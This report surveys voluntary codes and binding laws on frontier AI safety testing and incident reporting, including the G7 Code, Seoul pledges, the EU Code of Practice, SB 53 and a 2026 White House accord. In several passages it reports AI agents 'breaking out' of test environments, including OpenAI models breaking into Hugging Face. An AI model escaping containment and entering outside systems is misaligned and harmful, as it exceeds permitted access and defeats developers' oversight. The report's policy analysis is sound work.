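# Safety testing and incident reporting for advanced AI systems under voluntary international codes

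## What the codes are and whom they cover

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have drawn up several voluntary codes on the safety of the most capable AI models. The codes differ in detail and legal weight, but they all ask companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and to tell others when something goes wrong. The European Union, California and South Korea have since adopted binding laws that cover many of the same companies.

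The codes all respond to the same problem, which is that developers learn how their models behave before anyone else does. The company that trains a model runs the first tests on it, keeps the records of what it does in use and decides how much to publish, so everyone else depends on that company's account. California's legislators gave this as a reason for passing a law in 2025. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

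European officials have had the same difficulty. They spent months seeking access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A month later, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the EU's AI law in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

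### Basic vocabulary

An AI model is a program trained to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that help determine which output follows from which input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. An AI system is a product that combines a model with an interface, instructions and often access to other software. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing and running code, searching the web or sending messages. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of that part of the EU's AI Act, defines 68 terms, including "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "agent".

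Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, and each law defines that level differently. EU law uses the broader term "provider" for anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

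The EU's safety rules for the most capable models bind providers of models, not providers of systems. Yet a model with access to a web browser and a command line can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. The code addresses this in a recital, one of the explanatory clauses before the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the recital, in which signatories recognise that they should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

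### Voluntary codes, binding laws and the EU's combination

A company that breaks a purely voluntary code may face criticism but not a fine. One such code is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the G7 Code), which contains no penalties. The governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, describe it as "voluntary guidance" and call on organisations to follow it while governments work out more lasting rules. The pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul are also voluntary.

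California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a binding law, so it applies whether or not a company agrees to it. It carries civil penalties of up to $1 million. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The EU combines the two forms. Its AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes in much more detail one way to fulfil them. Two of the code's chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, is what this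 report calls the EU Code.

A provider that does not sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. It has to show that it complies by what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "alternative adequate means", and explain why those means are adequate. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Latham & Watkins suggests in *EU AI Act* (2025) that officials may in practice expect standards comparable to the code from providers that do not sign, but notes that holding them to the code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

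Regulators can still fine a company that follows the code, because adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the code's statement of objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Latham & Watkins point out that regulators will take the company's commitments into account when they set the amount. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the benefit of signing more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows the code also complies with the act.

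Most leading Western developers have signed. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. The AI Act still applies to any model that Meta or these Chinese developers place on the EU market.

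### How the instruments followed one another

The voluntary texts came first and the enforceable ones later:

- October 2023: the G7 governments publish the G7 Code.
- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments, hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, publish the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies sign at the summit, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Others join by February 2025.
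- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply on 2 August.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2026, as set out in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, after the 2024 session.
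- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

On the last of these dates, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to compel providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the office could previously engage with them only informally. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's access to the EU market. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web stressed that a company risks a fine merely by refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

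Staff numbers may limit what the office does with these powers. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A year later, 38 of the office's 145 staff were on the AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### Two meanings of "high-impact"

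Lawmakers in different jurisdictions have used "high-impact" to mean quite different things. In Article 3(64) of the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. The act uses this term to define its central concept, systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk that is specific to such capabilities and can spread widely, for instance through harm to public health or security.

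In South Korea, "high-impact" refers to sensitive uses. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines "High-Impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in any of a list of areas, including energy supply, drinking water, health care, hiring, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed without passing, took the same approach. Its first version left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. After complaints, the government proposed seven classes, beginning with decisions about employment, according to the law firm Fasken (2023). Burns, Gittens and colleagues list earlier government examples, including biometric identification and systems critical to health and safety.

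A simple program that ranks job applicants would be high-impact AI in South Korea, even if its capabilities were years behind the frontier. A frontier model used only to write poems has high-impact capabilities in the EU but falls into none of the areas that the Korean law names. The AI Act also regulates sensitive uses such as hiring, but it labels them "high-risk" and applies separate rules.

### Who is covered

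Voluntary instruments leave their boundaries loose, while the laws rely on numbers.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Training compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Code | Organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems" | No threshold | No threshold |
| Seoul pledges | Companies that signed | No threshold | No threshold |
| AI Act duties that the EU Code spells out | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold |
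| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year for large frontier developers |
| South Korean rules on large-scale AI | Providers of large-scale AI | 10²⁶ FLOP or more, plus two other conditions | No threshold |

The G7 governments never defined "most advanced", though they give foundation models and generative AI as examples. They invite universities, civil society groups and public bodies, as well as companies, to endorse the code. Leaving the term undefined keeps the code from going out of date as models improve, but it also lets each organisation decide whether the code applies to it, and outsiders cannot show that an organisation has decided wrongly.

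The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that the model will reach it. It may argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models end from the day it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

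The weakness of this method is that it uses a fixed compute threshold to identify the most advanced models, which keep changing. CSET counted GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, among the models above the threshold, though it has long since fallen behind the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the EU Code assumed that these duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. In their statement opening the Future of Life Institute edition, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add criteria that do not depend on compute.

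California set its threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A developer that spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a first version and 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning it has therefore trained a frontier model. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and must report what the law calls critical safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer, with group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during the bill's passage.

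A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between the two thresholds, and sells it in both the EU and California must notify the European Commission but has no obligations under SB 53. South Korea's law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses the same threshold as California, but according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The ministry in charge has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

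The EU threshold is easier to change than California's because the Commission can adjust it itself. An earlier draft of the California law let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers it covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

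Both laws largely exempt companies that adapt someone else's model. In the EU, such a company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to adapt the model. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act differ on models that a company never releases. California's definition applies once a developer begins training, so a model that stays inside the company can bring its developer under SB 53. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The European Commission says internal use can still count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the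 EU. A company that uses an unreleased model purely for its own research may therefore have duties in California and none yet in the EU.

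## What the G7 code asks and how companies report on it

The G7 Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on advanced AI that the G7 governments began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It contains 11 actions for organisations. Actions 1 to 4 cover testing, monitoring, publication and incident reporting. Some of the others have little to do with safety testing. For example, Action 7 concerns watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, and Action 9 encourages work on problems such as climate change.

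### Testing and monitoring

Under Action 1, organisations should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The G7 governments call for both "internal and independent external testing" and name one method, red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. Developers should document their tests and try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable.

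The governments list seven kinds of risk for testers to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a system that makes a weapon easier to develop
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- risks to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
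- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions, in which one event does serious damage to a whole city, field of activity or community

A tester can measure some of these risks directly, for instance by counting how many hacking exercises a model completes. Others, such as threats to democratic values, depend mostly on how people use a system after release. The Code specifies no test method for any of the seven risks and no result that should stop a release. The closest it comes to a standard is that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and that organisations should not develop or deploy them in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Each developer decides what counts as unreasonable or substantial.

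The Code's call for secure test environments is just as general. It does not specify whether a model may have internet access during testing, who should monitor it, or how a developer should check that the barriers around it work.

Under Action 2, organisations should monitor their AI systems after release for vulnerabilities (exploitable weaknesses), incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and should act on what they find. The governments suggest prizes and bounty schemes for outsiders who report flaws. Their wording is weaker on record-keeping, where organisations are only "encouraged to maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents". A company without these records has little to share when a government or another developer asks about past incidents.

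### Publication and the reporting of incidents

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report on every significant new release. Suggested contents include details of the safety evaluations, red-teaming results, the system's main limitations and its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness. A developer need not publish a report on a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is, because the action covers only releases.

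Action 4 asks organisations to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". They should share evaluation reports and information on safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. They could share these with other developers, governments, civil society, universities and the public.

Action 4 combines two activities that specialists now separate. NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a May 2026 workshop. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments to learn and prevent harm, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. A company can share a great deal of information without ever formally reporting an incident,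 and Action 4 would not distinguish it from a company that does both.

Action 4 lacks most of what an incident-reporting rule needs. It does not define an incident, and the Code does not incorporate the OECD's definitions. It sets no threshold of seriousness, no deadline and no penalty for failing to report. It refers to "relevant public authorities" without naming any. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the Code did not specify when the company should tell a government or which office it should contact.

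### The effect of "as appropriate"

All four actions contain qualifying phrases. In Action 1, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The governments rarely use the word "commit", and here the commitment is only to pay attention to the risks where the organisation thinks it appropriate, not to test for each of them. A developer that has never tested whether its model can copy itself could say that the risk was too remote to justify a test. Under Action 4, organisations share information with public authorities "as appropriate", so a company that tells no authority about an incident can say that it judged a report inappropriate, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise.

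The governments had reason to write it this way, since a testing schedule that suits OpenAI would make little sense for a university laboratory. They also described the Code as a living document and expected different countries to implement it differently. Critics have proposed two ways to tighten it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an academic article, recommends additions to the Code itself, including a common vocabulary and specific means of redress for people harmed by AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wants binding law instead. In a statement to the G7's 2025 summit, quoted in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, the group welcomed the process but warned that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

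### How a company files a report

In 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, universities and civil society groups. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested it between July and September that year, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Some of the companies that answer the questions also helped to shape them. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the work, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

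The framework opened in February 2025. Participating organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that these rules exclude organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process, although three of the 13 are EU members and may qualify. The United Arab Emirates is one of the 13, so G42, which signed the Seoul pledges, could not report from its home country.

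The organisation's own staff fill in the questionnaire online. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, most of them open-ended, with no page limit. The questions on testing and incidents followed the Code closely, as the text of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* makes clear:

| Subject | What the OECD asked each organisation |
|---|---|
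| Testing before release | How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? |
| Outside testers | Do you use independent experts to assess risks, and how? |
| Secure environments | When, if at all, do you test in secure environments, and how? |
| Use of test results | How do tests inform what you do about the risks you find? |
| Learning from incidents | Do you use incident reports, including those of other organisations? (yes or no) |
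| Incident records | Do you document the steps you take after an incident? |
| Sharing incidents | Do you share information about incidents with others, and do you report it publicly? |

All of these questions are about procedures. None asks an organisation to say how many incidents it has had or to describe one, so a company that had a serious incident could answer every question truthfully without mentioning it.

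After answering the questions, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may ask for supporting information that stays private. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation under a Hiroshima process brand, which it stresses is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

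An organisation can lose its place on the list if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, or is found to have acted inconsistently with its answers. Removal for such an inconsistency is the closest thing the framework has to a sanction. But the OECD does not check the answers, so a journalist, researcher or employee would normally have to expose the inconsistency first.

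### What companies reported in 2025

Nineteen organisations filed reports by the end of April 2025. They ranged from Google and Microsoft to a German consultancy and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September, analysed reports from 20 organisations. Five more reports came in by the end of December, bringing the first-round total to 25.

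Many of the 20 organisations reported red-teaming or other adversarial tests, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced methods, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the study. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD review of the first 19 reports, noted that companies increasingly used AI tools to test other AI systems. Some also practised purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together, and secure test environments were standard.

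OpenAI gave one of the more concrete accounts of outside testing. More than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch in 2024. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also names the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as testing partners. The company reports using secure environments when a model had not yet been widely released, when tests involved sensitive data, or when red-teaming risked leaks.

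These details show that outsiders took part in OpenAI's testing, but not how independent they were. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades leading developers, concluded that external reviews of frontier models were still "far from independent". The OECD had asked organisations only whether and how they used independent expertise, not who paid the testers, who chose what they tested, or whether they could publish without the developer's approval.

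Companies were less specific about incidents. The OECD's summary mentions incident response plans, industry collaborations and a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) cites an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

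It is hard to tell how much the members exchange. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the agreement's use as unclear. Seven months after OpenAI filed its answers with the OECD, the institute also found no information on any framework at the company for reporting serious incidents.

Several major developers filed no report in the first round. They included Meta and Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force, as well as xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and all of the leading Chinese companies. Amazon, one of 13 companies that had pledged to take part when the OECD launched the framework, did not publish its report until 31 October 2025, too late for the study. The other 12 published theirs in April.

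### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, companies that build applications on top of models, and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) can now each focus on the questions that suit their role. The OECD (2026) also made the form simpler and more structured, updated it to cover agents, and linked it to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The main aim was to attract smaller firms, and the OECD (2026) said the change extended the framework beyond large model developers. Companies again helped with the design. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft said it had contributed to version 2.0 through an informal OECD-led task force.

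More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, but fewer than half had done so by late November 2026. Some organisations that were not on the list of pledges, including Anthropic, also reported. By then the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, 31 of them dated 2 October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google had filed again, and Cohere had filed for the first time. France had become the largest source of reports, with 10, many from small firms.

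Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version but had not yet published a report for 2026. Meta and xAI had never filed a report. Meta and the Chinese developers had also not signed the EU's code, so some of the companies that outsiders know least about had stayed out of both voluntary schemes.

The framework also delivers information slowly. The OECD's rules for the pilot called for a new report at least every 12 months, but the second reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared more than 17 months after the first. The GPT-4o tests that OpenAI described in April 2025 were already about a year old, and its models had broken into another company's systems by the time its next report came out.

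### Comparable reports or unchecked self-description

Supporters mainly claim that the framework lets outsiders compare companies, because all of them answer the same questions in the same place, and that filling in the form improves how a company works.

So far there is little evidence that the reports are comparable. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 first-round reports and found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. They counted 10 pages in Anthropic's report, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. When the OECD asked how each company tests whether a system is ready to leave development, OpenAI wrote several paragraphs, while Anthropic wrote one sentence referring readers to a section of its website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions in the same way.

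A short answer does not mean that a company tests less, and the page it links to may contain more than a rival's full reply. But companies can change their web pages at any time, so a report made of links does not preserve what the company claimed when it filed. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, despite their ample resources, sometimes gave less detail than smaller organisations.

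In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributed the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured questionnaire. Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do this?", which a company can answer without explaining what it does. Version 2.0 addresses this complaint with separate roles and a more structured form, which may make the new reports easier to compare. Participants told the OECD, however, that they strongly objected to any ranking of reports, because it could penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But if readers can't tell strong answers from weak ones, a company with better practices gains little from describing them.

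The claim about internal discipline has more support, although mainly from the participants themselves. Several told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Bogen and colleagues heard similar accounts, and add that business customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier. But companies that volunteer are probably more inclined than others to find the exercise worthwhile. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and the companies' reasons for taking part included influence over regulation and clearer contracts with business clients. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* sorts these reasons by audience.

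The strongest objection is that nobody checks the companies' answers. Most of the reports that Bogen and colleagues read did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or benchmark scores, so readers could not tell whether the programmes worked. The OECD has sometimes presented companies' claims as findings. Its press release on the 2025 study, OECD (2025), opened by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence was the developers' own unverified answers.

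Bogen and colleagues regard the framework as an important advance. They disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and that one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Their proposals would still change the framework considerably. They want companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit and what it found. They also suggest that companies might update their reports after a major incident or a large jump in capability, instead of on a fixed cycle. Version 2.0 still invites updates once a year.

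## Pledges companies have made to governments

The G7 governments addressed their code to any organisation that wanted to follow it. Other pledges name the companies that made them, so outsiders can check which companies have kept them.

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At the next summit, in Seoul a few weeks later, companies made a longer and more specific set of promises.

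### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The list later grew to 20 companies, including two more from China, MiniMax and 01.ai. China's government did not sign the declaration that other governments issued at the summit.

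The central idea came from the industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces it to safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In a safety framework, a company sets out which severe risks it looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. The Seoul signatories promised to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
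2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
3. explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold
5. publish a framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The document's firmest wording is in the fourth promise, where the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep a risk below the threshold. The G7 Code has no equivalent commitment.

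The wording on outside testers is looser. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so.

The companies promised very little about incidents. They pledged "to work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but they did not promise to notify a government, or anyone else, when one of their models caused harm.

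### How a threshold works

The Seoul thresholds mark the point at which a risk becomes intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company whose model reaches a threshold must add safeguards, and may then proceed if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough.

Suppose a company is worried about biological weapons. It recruits volunteers with basic laboratory training and gives them a written planning task that stands in for part of the work of making a weapon. Half can use only a search engine, while the other half can also use the company's model. The company sets its threshold at the point where the volunteers with the model succeed twice as often as the others.

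In the first test, 10% of the search-engine group and 15% of the model group succeed. The ratio is 1.5, so the model is below the threshold. The signatories also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, so the company tests the next version too. This time 10% of the search-engine group and 25% of the model group succeed, and the ratio of 2.5 is above the threshold. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tightens the security around the weights. When it repeats the test with these safeguards on, the model group's success rate falls to 11%, and the company may release the model. If the volunteers had kept finding ways round every safeguard, the company would have had to keep its promise and withhold the model.

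The company's choices affect the result at each step. It chooses the task and the volunteers, and if it had set the threshold at three times instead of two, the second version would have passed without safeguards. The signatories accepted some limits on this freedom. They promised to explain how they set each threshold, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to define thresholds so that someone could tell whether a model had crossed them. They also agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". But no outside body has to approve the threshold or confirm the test result.

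### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers made voluntary AI Safety Commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes these as similar to the Seoul commitments and attributes the text to CAICT, a Chinese state research institute. Only three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the domestic pledge included many developers that had not signed the international one.

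### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, is a single page of commitments, much shorter than the Seoul text. It was prompted by a series of breakouts, accidents in which an AI agent leaves its test environment and acts on outside systems without permission. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed breakouts during 2026. Trump signed the accord at the White House on 29 September that year with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

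Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the "four layers" of controls and audits that companies should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
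- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The clause on hacking is a direct response to the breakouts. At Seoul, the companies had focused on what a model might enable people to do after its release, and said little about what it might do on its own during training or testing.

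Meta's part in the accord is surprising because the company had stayed out of the EU and G7 schemes. Semafor and Politico reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft (summarised in Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

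The original accord, which Trump called "morally binding", had no deadlines or penalties. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

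| | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Testing | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| If a model proves dangerous | Add safeguards, and stop if none is adequate | Fix the problems found |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | External auditor or evaluator |
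| Incidents | "Work toward information sharing" | Reports to the company's own board |

The accord provides for more scrutiny than the Seoul commitments but has weaker consequences. An auditor can check whether a company's controls work as designed, but the accord includes no promise about how dangerous a model may be before the company must stop. Its four layers also do not require anyone to tell the government about an incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force separately told developers in October to report incidents.

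Critics doubted that the companies could be trusted to supervise themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same article reported that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures in some form, or had previously committed to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

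### Whether companies keep their pledges

Of the Seoul promises, the promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The deadline had passed about nine months earlier. The 12 companies that did publish include some beyond the famous American laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Naver and G42 as well as Amazon.

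A published framework may still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. They used 65 weighted criteria, some drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism was that vague wording made it hard to predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

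In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a list of criteria for judging whether each had done what it promised. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

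These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers found the commitments so vague that it was often unclear which steps would satisfy them, so the rubric partly reflects their own reading. They also concluded from public information that much of what companies had done to fulfil their promises remained highly uncertain. A low score could therefore mean that a company had done little or disclosed little. The researchers blamed the design of the pledges, because the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public about their progress.

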